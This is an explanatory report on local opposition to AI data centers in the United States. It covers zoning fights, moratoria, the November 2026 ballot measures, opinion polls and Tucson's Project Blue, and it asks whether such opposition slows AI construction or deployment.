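# Local Opposition to AI and Whether It Slows Data Centers and Deployment

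## How a local government can stop an AI project

Local opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort of residents, councils, voters and customers to keep AI systems, or the buildings that house them, out of a particular place. Its targets include police cameras, driverless taxis and features in consumer software, but many of the largest disputes concern data centers, buildings full of computers in which companies train and run AI models. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 local restrictions on American data centers by October 2026, 534 of them adopted that year. A company can copy a finished model to another country in an afternoon, but the computers that run it need land, and the people nearby often have some say over that land. The number of refusals is not enough to show whether they change the course of AI or only where, when and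 on what terms companies build and use it.

### What an AI data center needs from a place

AI companies pack their chips close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. One cabinet-sized rack of current Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. All of that electricity becomes heat, which the site must remove with fans, chillers or evaporating water. The site also needs backup generators, which typically burn diesel. Much of what neighbors complain about comes from this cooling and backup equipment.

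Developers state the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. The figure may be IT power, which covers only the computing hardware, or total facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to total facility power by multiplying by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. Both figures are capacities, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The largest AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses. Its IT power was about 1,037 MW, or just over one gigawatt. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

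Training a model and running it for users (inference) make different demands on a site. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so to a grid planner the building resembles a large, steady factory. Inference rises and falls with users' activity over the day, and operators can seldom postpone a request while a user is waiting. Because training needs so much power, companies do it wherever they can get that power in one place, which in the United States has often meant Texas, the Midwest and the South.

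The case for running chatbots near their users is weak. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, by Epoch AI's calculation, while a model needs on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words. However, only some inference can move far, according to *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026), partly because some tasks depend on other systems and stored data at a particular site. Inference is also often assumed to need a site near its users, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes inference facilities as commonly urban and therefore small.

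Even a single training run no longer has to happen in one town. Microsoft announced in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it had connected data centers in the two places to train models together. They are roughly 700 miles apart, GeekWire reported. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI judged that spreading a very large run over dozens of sites is technically feasible. A company that loses one site can therefore usually use another, if it has power.

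### From a quiet site visit to a running campus

In New Carlisle, a town of fewer than 2,000 people in St. Joseph County, decisions about Amazon's project began months before the public announcement in April 2024. Weise and Metz (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that over a dozen people from Amazon had visited the town's corn and soybean fields before June 2023, and that the company owned the land by early 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) uses satellite images to date the start of land clearing to February 9, 2024.

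This sequence is common. Quartz (2026) describes the usual methods: shell companies that hide the buyer's name, nondisclosure agreements with local officials, and land options, which tie up a parcel before any public review by giving a developer the right to buy it later. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) reports that state, county, city and utility officials knew of a proposed campus in Hermantown, Minnesota, for a year before a records request revealed it. At this stage, only landowners who decline to sell and officials who decline to sign a nondisclosure agreement can refuse, because other residents don't yet know about the project.

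Zoning is usually the first public decision, and it gives a council its strongest power. Where existing rules allow a data center, the developer can build "by right", without a discretionary council vote. Where the land is zoned for farming, elected officials normally have to vote to change the zoning. Hunt (2026) reported that in December 2025, after a ten-hour meeting, the St. Joseph County Council refused to rezone more farmland near New Carlisle for a $13 billion data center project. The refusal did not affect Amazon's separate campus nearby, which Epoch AI estimates grew from 626 MW that month to 1,037 MW in October 2026.

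A refusal does not always stop a project. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres for the developer Related Digital. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued, alleging exclusionary zoning, which means unfairly limiting what owners may do with their land, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The township, which has 2,277 residents, settled. The court settlement let the project go ahead on terms that included $8 million for fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for a community fund, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. By April 2026 the companies had financing and said major construction was well under way, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

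Local governments mostly don't control a data center's power connection. State regulators, not the township, decided on the contracts under which the utility DTE would supply Saline's data center with more than a gigawatt. One regulator, Peretick, told Michigan Public (2025) that the contracts would benefit DTE's other customers by about $300 million a year. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that the published versions were too heavily redacted to prove such claims. Sometimes part of the connection does need a local vote. In Birmingham, Alabama, opponents of Nebius's planned 300 MW data center fought over its substation before the zoning board for months, but the city attorney then concluded that the substation needed no city approval, according to WBHM (2026).

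In Indiana, the state also issues the air permits that cover the backup generators. Residents may comment, but the Indiana Department of Environmental Management decides. Its *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024) invited residents to discuss one Amazon permit at New Carlisle, and its *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) invited comments on a proposed change to another.

Control over water is more local. Amazon needed a wastewater agreement with the neighboring city of South Bend, which required approval from the city's Board of Public Works, so the board could have refused it. The public had little information with which to judge the agreement. It refers to a nondisclosure agreement between Amazon and the city, and the volume of water the campus uses remains a trade secret, although the county's economic development director, Bill Schalliol, told Hunt that Amazon intends to use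 cooling water on only about seven days a year.

Three county bodies approved the tax incentives on one day in August 2024, and each could have voted no. Data Center Dynamics reported a 7–2 vote to halve Amazon's property tax over ten years and grant a further exemption lasting 35 years. Amy Drake, one of the two opponents, was troubled that homeowners would be unlikely to get similar tax relief. Schalliol put the company's net savings at about $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. Weise and Metz later reported that the county's tax breaks could be worth $4 billion, but by then Amazon planned almost twice as many buildings.

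Rejecting the tax abatement probably would not have stopped Amazon's project in New Carlisle. ABC57's *County Council advances tax abatements for Amazon Data Center* noted that construction had already started when the council took up the abatement. Amazon owned the land and had been clearing it for six months. A refusal would have cost the company money and might have made it reconsider later phases, but it had already decided to build there. The first seven buildings were running by June 2025.

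### Why a pause usually spares the project that provoked it

A council that feels rushed can adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving applications. This power comes from the state. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota grant it explicitly, and some other states treat it as part of a city's general power to protect health and welfare. Pennsylvania's supreme court has rejected that reasoning, and West Virginia bars any local limits on large data centers, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*.

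Most such pauses apply only to new projects. In North Carolina, the General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* sets the limits. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium cannot apply to a project that has a valid building permit, or one whose complete application for a special use permit the government has accepted. It also cannot apply to a development on which the owner has spent substantially in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval. Other applicants who filed in time may have to wait until the pause ends, but they can then use "permit choice", a rule that lets them choose the regulations in force when they filed. UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button* confirms that this choice survives a moratorium.

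The exemptions rest on the idea of a vested right, which means that the government may not change the rules for an owner who has gone far enough under the old ones. According to the law firm Vorys, the right vests in some states with a complete application or an issued permit, while others require both an approval and substantial spending in reliance on it. The federal Constitution also requires compensation when government takes property. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a temporary ban on building could in theory be a taking and that courts must decide case by case. Exempting pending applications is one way a cautious city attorney reduces that risk.

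Charlotte, North Carolina, paused new applications in June 2026 and later extended the pause to October 2027. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that residents may still notice construction because the pause does not stop approved projects or affect adopted rezonings. A project that still needs a rezoning is easier to stop because the council has not yet approved it.

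Birmingham's pause of March 2026 ran for 180 days and covered new or expanding facilities of 20 MW or more. Bowser reported in *The Birmingham Times* that it exempted the Nebius project and the expansion of an existing DC BLOX data center, the two specific projects that people in the city could identify. Miklian suggests that pauses often miss such projects because a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against but also puts the project beyond the reach of a pause on new applications.

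### The threat to build elsewhere

Scholars of local politics long expected councils to approve development. The political scientist Paul Peterson argued in *City Limits* (1981) that a city's government has to pursue development because its tax base depends on capital and workers that can move elsewhere. In 1976, the sociologist Harvey Molotch had described the coalition that pursues it, a "growth machine" of landowners, developers and allied officials who gain from more intensive use of land while everybody else bears the costs. In both accounts, a firm's strongest bargaining advantage is that it can leave. Officials who want to keep the investment offer tax breaks, but Miklian notes from later research that these often go to firms that had already decided where to locate.

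A firm's threat to build elsewhere works only on people who want it to stay. Residents who oppose the data center would welcome its departure. Miklian makes this argument about data centers because they bring few of the usual benefits for their size. New Carlisle partly supports it. The campus had 935 full-time employees in December 2025, when Epoch AI estimated its capital cost at $23.7 billion, or about $25 million per job. Still, 935 jobs paying an average of about $77,000 a year are significant relative to a town of fewer than 2,000 people.

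Many of the officials who vote on these projects want the money, but the next election changes their calculation. In Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, a proposed data center would have funded half the city's budget. Mayor John Higdon told Levy that messages from residents ran "999 to one against" and that any council member who approved the project would have lost office. The developers withdrew it. This seems to qualify Peterson's theory rather than refute it. The theory describes officials well when few voters are watching, which also gives developers a reason to prefer nondisclosure agreements.

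Three things limit the residents' advantage. First, some residents want better terms rather than no project, and they lose if the firm leaves. Saline's fire service, for example, would not have received its $8 million if the developer had left. Second, a developer who wants to stay can sue, or can turn to a state government that wants the investment and has the power to overrule the council. Third, the firm's departure may not resolve the residents' complaint, since a household worried about its electricity bill gains little if the same data center connects to the same regional grid from the next county.

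### What counts as stopping, and what counts as slowing

A council vote does not by itself determine what happens to a project. Miklian distinguishes between whether a restriction is adopted, whether it binds a particular project, and what finally happens to that project. The same distinctions apply to a canceled camera contract or a withdrawn software feature. The outcomes fall into five categories.

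| Outcome | What happens to the project or product |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | The company abandons it, and nothing equivalent takes its place elsewhere. |
| Delay | It goes ahead in the same place, later than it otherwise would have. |
| Displacement | It goes ahead in another place, with another supplier or in another form. |
| Approval on changed terms | It goes ahead where the company planned it, under obligations or limits that the company had not offered. |
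| No effect | It goes ahead as planned. |

Saline is a case of approval on changed terms. Birmingham's moratorium had no effect on Nebius. Cancellation and displacement are hard to tell apart, because a developer that used a shell company to hide its identity in one county can do so again in the next, and a project that seems cancelled may reappear a year later under another name. A dispute can also have more than one outcome, as when a company waits a year and then builds with quieter fans.

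"Slowing AI" can mean three things. Slower construction means less computing capacity is running on a given date than there would have been without the opposition. Slower deployment means fewer people, firms and agencies use AI, or they use it for fewer tasks. Slower progress in capabilities means the most capable models (frontier models) reach a given level of ability later.

Slowing data center construction does not automatically slow AI deployment. Capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Better chips and software can therefore make up for some data centers that don't get built. Deployment can also slow without any change in construction, as when a city keeps driverless taxis off its streets.

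Construction affects AI capabilities even less directly. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent. If capacity runs short, they can try to outbid other users for it. A shortage might also reduce experiments rather than the final training of a new model, which accounts for a small share of research computing at the three companies that Epoch AI examined. Fewer experiments could well slow progress. But local refusals would delay frontier models only if the lost capacity were large, the developers could not replace it from other sites or other users, and a lack of computing were limiting their progress at the time.

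## County pauses and ballot votes in the United States

American local governments adopted 11 restrictions on data centers between 2017 and the end of 2024, 58 in 2025, and 534 in the first ten months of 2026, by Miklian's count. Part of that rise may be an artifact of the inventory behind the count, which relies on a systematic search that ran only from May to July 2026 and could have missed older pauses that had already lapsed. But the search would have to have missed hundreds of them to explain most of the increase.

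### How scattered zoning fights became a wave

Data centers were already an issue in the November 2025 state elections, though Fortune (2025) cautioned that no exit poll showed whether people had voted with them in mind. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Most of these governments wanted time to write standards, not a permanent ban.

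Many of the fights began with one project. In Charlotte, members of the local branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation knocked on doors near a data center that American Tower was building, and one told Carolina Public Press that many residents had never heard of it. The city council then voted unanimously for a pause, which did not cover that project or another nearby. In Rowan County, also in North Carolina, residents organized against a 400-acre project by Edged Energy. The commissioners passed a one-year moratorium, but it did not apply to the project. Salisbury, the county seat, changed its rules at the request of a different developer to let developers apply to build data centers there.

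Councils soon began acting without a pending proposal. Hillsborough, a North Carolina town of just under 10,000 people, adopted a two-month pause although no developer had applied and nobody spoke at the public hearing. Its mayor, Mark Bell, said the town's water and sewer systems could not support a hyperscale data center. Data Center Watch (2026) lists similar cases in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Superior, Wisconsin, paused development after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

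Miklian found restrictions in 445 counties, and most of them (256) had no recorded data center project. Another 147 had a known project by the time of the first restriction, and in the remaining 42 the project came later or the order was unclear. The list of 2,191 projects combines two data center databases with federal permit records and Epoch AI's data, so it cannot include proposals that developers have kept private. Some of the 256 counties may have been reacting to rumors or, like Harpersville, Alabama, to developers contacting neighboring communities. Counties with a recorded project were still much more likely to adopt a restriction. About 27 percent did, against 10 percent of counties without a recorded project.

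Councils and campaigners also copied one another. Iowa Public Radio reported in July 2026 that Linn County had paused new applications, and seven weeks later the city council of Waterloo, in another Iowa county, did the same. Waterloo residents had pressed for a pause after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. In Ohio, the Conserve Ohio campaign helped local leaders draft ballot language, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted in June 2026 on what would be California's first permanent ban. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that the organizers hoped other cities would follow. Between June and late October, local governments in the state passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums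 or bans, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

### What opponents object to

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent of all respondents who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

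The level of opposition depends on how the question is asked. Gallup mentioned AI and asked people to choose between favoring and opposing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and it found lower opposition, at 49 percent in February and March and 61 percent in June and July (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). A quarter of its summer respondents chose neither. The surveys are closer on strong opposition, which Annenberg put at 44 percent in the summer. Another 2026 poll, reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, found only 4 percent strongly in support.

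In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position on data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land they wanted for other uses, and a similar share expected higher electricity bills or other costs. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself. Fifty-five percent of supporters mentioned jobs, a benefit that many opponents doubt. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites interview research which found that residents often regard the jobs as few compared with those from other industrial projects.

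Secrecy hardly appears in Gallup's list, but it is prominent online. Koyama and colleagues used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers and then grouped the arguments against them. Scarce resources accounted for 42.8 percent, and disputes over siting and secrecy for 34.2 percent. Critical posts outnumbered favorable ones by 2.6 to 1, but that ratio is a poor measure of opinion because the labeling rules counted news reports of rejected data centers as critical. The same rule may have enlarged the siting category. However, campaigners in Charlotte also heard complaints about secrecy when they went door to door. A council can address such complaints by publishing the terms, without stopping any projects.

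Some of this opposition is to AI itself. Mark Ortiz, who helped organize the opposition in Rowan County, told Carolina Public Press that people there had concerns about AI apart from the buildings. But the growth in opposition during 2026 seems to have another cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while the share of Americans who expected AI to affect the country badly stayed at around 40 percent. People who used AI often were much more optimistic about it than people who never did, yet 60 percent of frequent users opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. Many people who oppose local data centers evidently still use AI, so their opposition does little to reduce demand for it.

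### Two pauses that spared Nebius

Residents and environmental advocates in Birmingham, Alabama, told the city that large data centers offered little in return for their noise and heavy use of utilities. The city council unanimously adopted a 180-day pause on March 3, 2026, after a public hearing. The pause covered only applications filed after that date, so the Nebius and DC BLOX projects, which were already in permitting, continued under the old rules.

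The vote was a success for residents who wanted a say over future data centers, because it gave them six months to argue for better rules. But as Miklian points out, it did not help anyone trying to stop Nebius or DC BLOX.

Nebius met similar opposition in Independence, Missouri, where residents wanted a public vote on the city's tax incentives for its data center. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that they filed a petition on March 3, 2026. The city replied that its charter did not allow a referendum on the subject, the residents sued, and on March 25 a judge sided with the city. Independence did adopt a pause on new data center and battery storage applications, but it expressly exempted the Nebius project.

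Both cities appear in a count of local restrictions, although neither pause affected the disputed project. Tracking individual projects is a better way to test whether opposition slows data centers.

### Whether early restrictions stop construction

Counties that restrict data centers after an announcement tend to do it quickly. Miklian followed 274 counties from their first announced project and found that 33, about one in eight, adopted their first restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. Nine more did so in the next six months, and twelve in the year after that. Across all counties and months in the study, a county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction was about 0.1%. In the six months starting with an announcement, that monthly chance rose by about 1.8 percentage points.

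Miklian examined the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month, and counted a project as "exposed" if its county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, 18 of the 110 exposed projects (16 percent) had started construction, compared with 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

Most of that large gap reflects how recent the exposed projects are. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so these had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the others had years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more, so the data are consistent with a sizable reduction in construction or with none. Only 15 exposed projects had been observed for a full year, so longer follow-up would help.

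The cancellations don't clearly show that the pauses stopped projects. Developers had cancelled 24 of the exposed projects, or 22 percent, compared with 9 percent of the others. But only eight of the 24 cancellations clearly came after the restriction, while ten came before it and six came in the same month. Counting only the cancellations that came after a restriction, or may have, gives a rate of between 7 and 13 percent, which is not clearly different from the rate for the other projects. This comparison is rough because the other projects had more time in which to fail. Some developers may also have dropped projects because they couldn't get financing or a grid connection, just as the county was writing its rules.

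Projects that faced an early restriction were least likely to have started construction in counties with no recorded opposition. Miklian had expected the fewest starts where residents had organized before the restriction. In counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, 17 of 71 such projects had started, compared with one of 39 in counties with no recorded opposition. After adjustment, projects in the first group were about as likely to have started as projects that faced no early restriction, while those in the second were 20 percentage points less likely. The difference between the two groups is 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1.

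The evidence does not show that protest helps developers. Miklian's explanation is that residents may organize only after a project has filed for permits, as in Birmingham, when a pause on new applications no longer affects it. Advanced projects may also attract protest because they have a named company and machines on the land, whereas many announced projects have little more than an option on a field. These less advanced projects would be less likely to start whatever the county did.

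The protest records are also unreliable. When language models checked 100 entries from one of the four sources used to identify opposition, they found full support for the named group in seven and partial support in ten. Some of the quiet counties may have had protests that nobody recorded. Matching restrictions to projects by county is another problem, because a city's ordinance does not bind a project outside the city. Nebius's data center in Independence counts as exposed even though the city exempted it by name. Removing it changes the estimated gap to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

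Miklian claims more in the abstract and introduction than these results support. The introduction describes restrictions adopted within six months as the most effective at halting construction, but the main tables don't compare early restrictions with late ones. They show only when counties adopted restrictions and how exposed projects compared with all others. The abstract also refers to a strong spillover between neighboring counties. The relevant test, for neighbors that share an opposition group, rests on five adoptions and its interval includes zero. Miklian later calls it inconclusive.

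The claim about local news has a similar weakness. In 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets, journalists had covered a project by the month it first appeared in the records, compared with 40 percent of counties with fewer outlets. That coverage probably helped residents find out in time, and in 15 counties reporters even gave the date of an upcoming meeting, typically 12 days ahead. But it made little difference to how councils voted. Counties with coverage adopted restrictions at almost the same rate as counties without it, 11 of 82 against 10 of 82.

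### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters have favored limiting data centers far more consistently than councils have. On November 3, 2026, they did so in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed development.

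Some of these votes could undo an approval that a council had already given, which a pause on new applications cannot do. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city had rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the decision and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia. In November, voters rejected all four rezonings. Other measures set rules for later projects. Grove City, Ohio, for instance, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

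Miklian gives a different total, 42 out of 42. The two counts mostly agree once the measures are sorted by type.

| Type of question and result | Bonatesta | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Binding restriction approved | 25 | 26 |
| Advisory restriction approved | 2 | 3 |
| Binding permission or agreement rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory support for development rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Binding review requirement rejected (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Not counted |
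| Total | 41 | 42 |

The lists must also differ in some entries, because Miklian counts eight states and the Ballotpedia list covers nine besides North Dakota. Miklian writes in the abstract that voters rejected all 42 data center proposals. This is misleading, because 29 of the 42 were proposals to restrict data centers, and voters approved them.

Miklian's list includes only questions specific to data centers, so it omits Harwood. Harwood's measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large development. It lost by 325 votes to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). This was the only apparent win for data centers that day, but the measure would not have affected Applied Digital's project in Harwood. The company already had its land there, 320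 acres that the council had rezoned in September 2025. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers. The residents who had proposed the measure blamed a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

In the 42 votes on Miklian's list, the restrictive side won between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote, with a median of 77.2 percent. Party made little difference. Of the 38 places that could be matched with 2024 presidential election results, 29 had voted Republican. Restriction won 79.7 percent in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had taken 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had taken 64.7 percent.

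These places are not a fair sample of the country. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Organized opponents also put most of the measures on the ballot. Of 38 measures counted in September, 31 had qualified through citizens' petitions (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). The results also leave out failed petitions. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and in Marana, Arizona, the town clerk ruled the petitions invalid because they lacked legal descriptions of the land. A proposed statewide ban in Ohio also fell short of signatures. Still, the median of 77 percent is not far above the 71 percent that Gallup found nationwide, so the organized towns may not be so unusual in their opinions.

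The effect on other elections is less clear. In an NBC exit poll cited by Whalen, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. However, the question covered both subjects, and the figure does not show which candidates benefited. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

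### What cities and voters did next

*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) follows several cities after the election, of which Boise, Idaho, moved first. Mayor Lauren McLean proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 6, and the council adopted it four days later with immediate effect, although the city had no applications for such a project. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its existing pause to the end of June 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, had adopted a four-month pause in August to write its rules. On November 9, its council debated the rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission. Memphis, which had adopted a short pause in October, was also still discussing permanent rules.

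A pause that ends in zoning rules may allow data centers on stricter terms or make them impossible in practice, depending on the size limits, noise limits and distances from homes in the final ordinance. Most of the 2026 pauses have not yet reached that point. Of the 603 restrictions in Miklian's count, 502 were still active in their original form and 46 had been extended, while 30 had been replaced, 19 had expired and six had been rescinded.

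By November 13, 2026, the side favoring restrictions had won 46 of the year's 47 local measures on data centers, including all six earlier votes (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures allowing up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is building there (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*), which brings the restrictive side's total to 46 of 49.

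Platt (2026) reported in July, in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*, that opponents in Clarksville began to object only after the developers had started clearing trees. Residents gathered enough signatures to force the votes on the financing and an agreement on payments in place of taxes, but not on whether Serverfarm could build. A "no" vote might have made the project more expensive for the company, but it would not by itself have revoked permission for a site already under construction.

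Two more votes are due in December. Hollis, Maine, will vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on a ban on data centers that draw 25 MW or more. The company Stark Power plans one there but still needs the city's approval, so voters have a chance to refuse a specific project before construction begins.

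## Tucson's refusal of Project Blue

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned $3.6 billion data center designed to use city water. The developer is now building on the same land without that water. It could complete the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

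### A buyer the county could not name

On June 17, 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, which includes Tucson, voted 3–2 to rezone 290 acres of county land southeast of the city and sell them to the developer Beale Infrastructure. Beale would build, but not operate, a data center there that officials called Project Blue. The county promised to name the operator later. The price was $20.8 million, according to Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025), and the county could buy the land back if Beale failed to meet its obligations.

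County officials had known the intended operator since 2023. AZ Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025) describes a nondisclosure agreement in which the county promised to conceal the role of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The promise ran for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. Unless the law required disclosure, officials could not tell even other county staff. If anyone filed a records request, the county had to give the company ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to block the release. According to This Is Tucson, the company had told its local partners that it would withdraw if its name came out. Reporters published the name in July. Amazon would say only that it had carried out standard due diligence in Arizona, and Beale denied having any agreement with Amazon.

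The public also had no figures for water or power when the supervisors voted. The Arizona Daily Star reported that representatives of Beale and the two utilities declined to give estimates at the meeting. A month later, the City of Tucson published figures in *Project Blue* (2025), a fact sheet that presented the project as a model of responsible development. The first phase would need 250 to 350 MW and an average of 440 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). The full campus would need 400 to 600 MW and 870 acre-feet. Beale was also exploring a second site, inside the city, of 500 to 700 MW.

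### Why the project needed the city

Beale planned to cool the computers with reclaimed water, which in Tucson is mostly treated wastewater. The site lay outside the city limits, so the council had to annex it before the city's utility, Tucson Water, would serve it. The council also had to approve an 18-mile pipeline. Beale offered to spend $100 million on the pipeline and an underground storage facility and then give both to the city. For up to two years, until the pipeline was ready, the first phase would have used drinking water for cooling.

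Annexation would have given Tucson a good deal of control. The draft agreement, as summarized on the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page, capped the water for each site. For persistent overuse, Beale would have had to pay damages of about $750 per acre-foot on top of normal rates or provide replacement water, and the city could have shut off the supply if Beale did neither. The city also expected the first phase to bring in $97 million in tax revenue over ten years.

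Many residents did not trust these terms. They objected mainly to the project's secrecy and its demand for water and electricity. According to the Arizona Daily Star, outside critics argued that the city could not effectively enforce Beale's promise to replace more water than the project used. Tucson Electric Power (TEP), which would supply the site, was separately seeking to raise residential bills by an average of 14 percent.

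On August 6, without waiting for the public hearing the council had scheduled for August 19, the mayor and all six council members voted to end negotiations and drop the annexation. Council member Nikki Lee had warned the day before that ending the project "removes us from the process entirely and places that responsibility elsewhere", as quoted in New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*. Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson council blocks Amazon data center after public outcry* reported that Mayor Regina Romero warned the project could still go ahead on land outside the city's control.

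### How Beale kept the site

Many observers expected the refusal to end the deal because the land sale was conditional on annexation, according to the Arizona Daily Star. But Beale argued that the condition existed to protect the buyer, and waived it. Matt Heinz, a supervisor who had voted for the sale, said that nothing short of evidence of crime or fraud would give the county grounds to back out, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Lee Ziesche of the No Desert Data Center Coalition, the main opposition group, wanted the county to refuse anyway and thought the likely lawsuit was worth fighting. The sale closed on December 24, 2025.

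The city's vote had therefore blocked a water supply and a pipeline, but not the building. Beale said after the vote that other cooling designs were possible and that it had not pursued them because the city wanted the pipeline. In September it chose air cooling with a closed loop, which recirculates the same water. Beale told the Arizona Daily Star that filling the loop could take one to three million gallons, or roughly three to nine acre-feet, and that manufacturers recommend replacing the water every five to ten years. Cooling this way takes a larger share of the electricity. Beale said the complex would need no more power in total, but that less of it would go to computing.

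Beale apparently lost its operator because of the new design. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon had left because its operations were incompatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta instead. Heinz confirmed Amazon's departure in KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*. In early December Beale still had no customer, though one of its executives told AZ Luminaria that the company would have one by the time the data center opened.

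Before the sale closed, the county tried to get Beale's promises in writing. AZ Luminaria's *Pima County supervisors approve agreement outlining Beale’s commitments on Project Blue* (2025) lists the results. Beale may use water only for domestic needs such as bathrooms and kitchens, and must give $15 million to the community over the project's life. It promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to match its consumption with renewable energy, with an annual outside check. The county was in a poor position to demand more because it had agreed to the sale six months earlier and, according to Heinz, could not easily withdraw.

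The project did not depend on the city for electricity either. On December 3 the state's utility regulator voted 4–1 to approve a ten-year contract between TEP and a Beale affiliate. The contract sets minimum monthly payments and requires the data center to pay for infrastructure that serves it alone, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Approves TEP Energy Supply Agreement* (2025). Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson argued that rejecting the contract would only have put Beale on ordinary rates without these protections, because TEP has to serve every customer in its territory. Rachel Walden, who dissented, supports data centers but wanted a longer contract and tougher penalties for leaving early.

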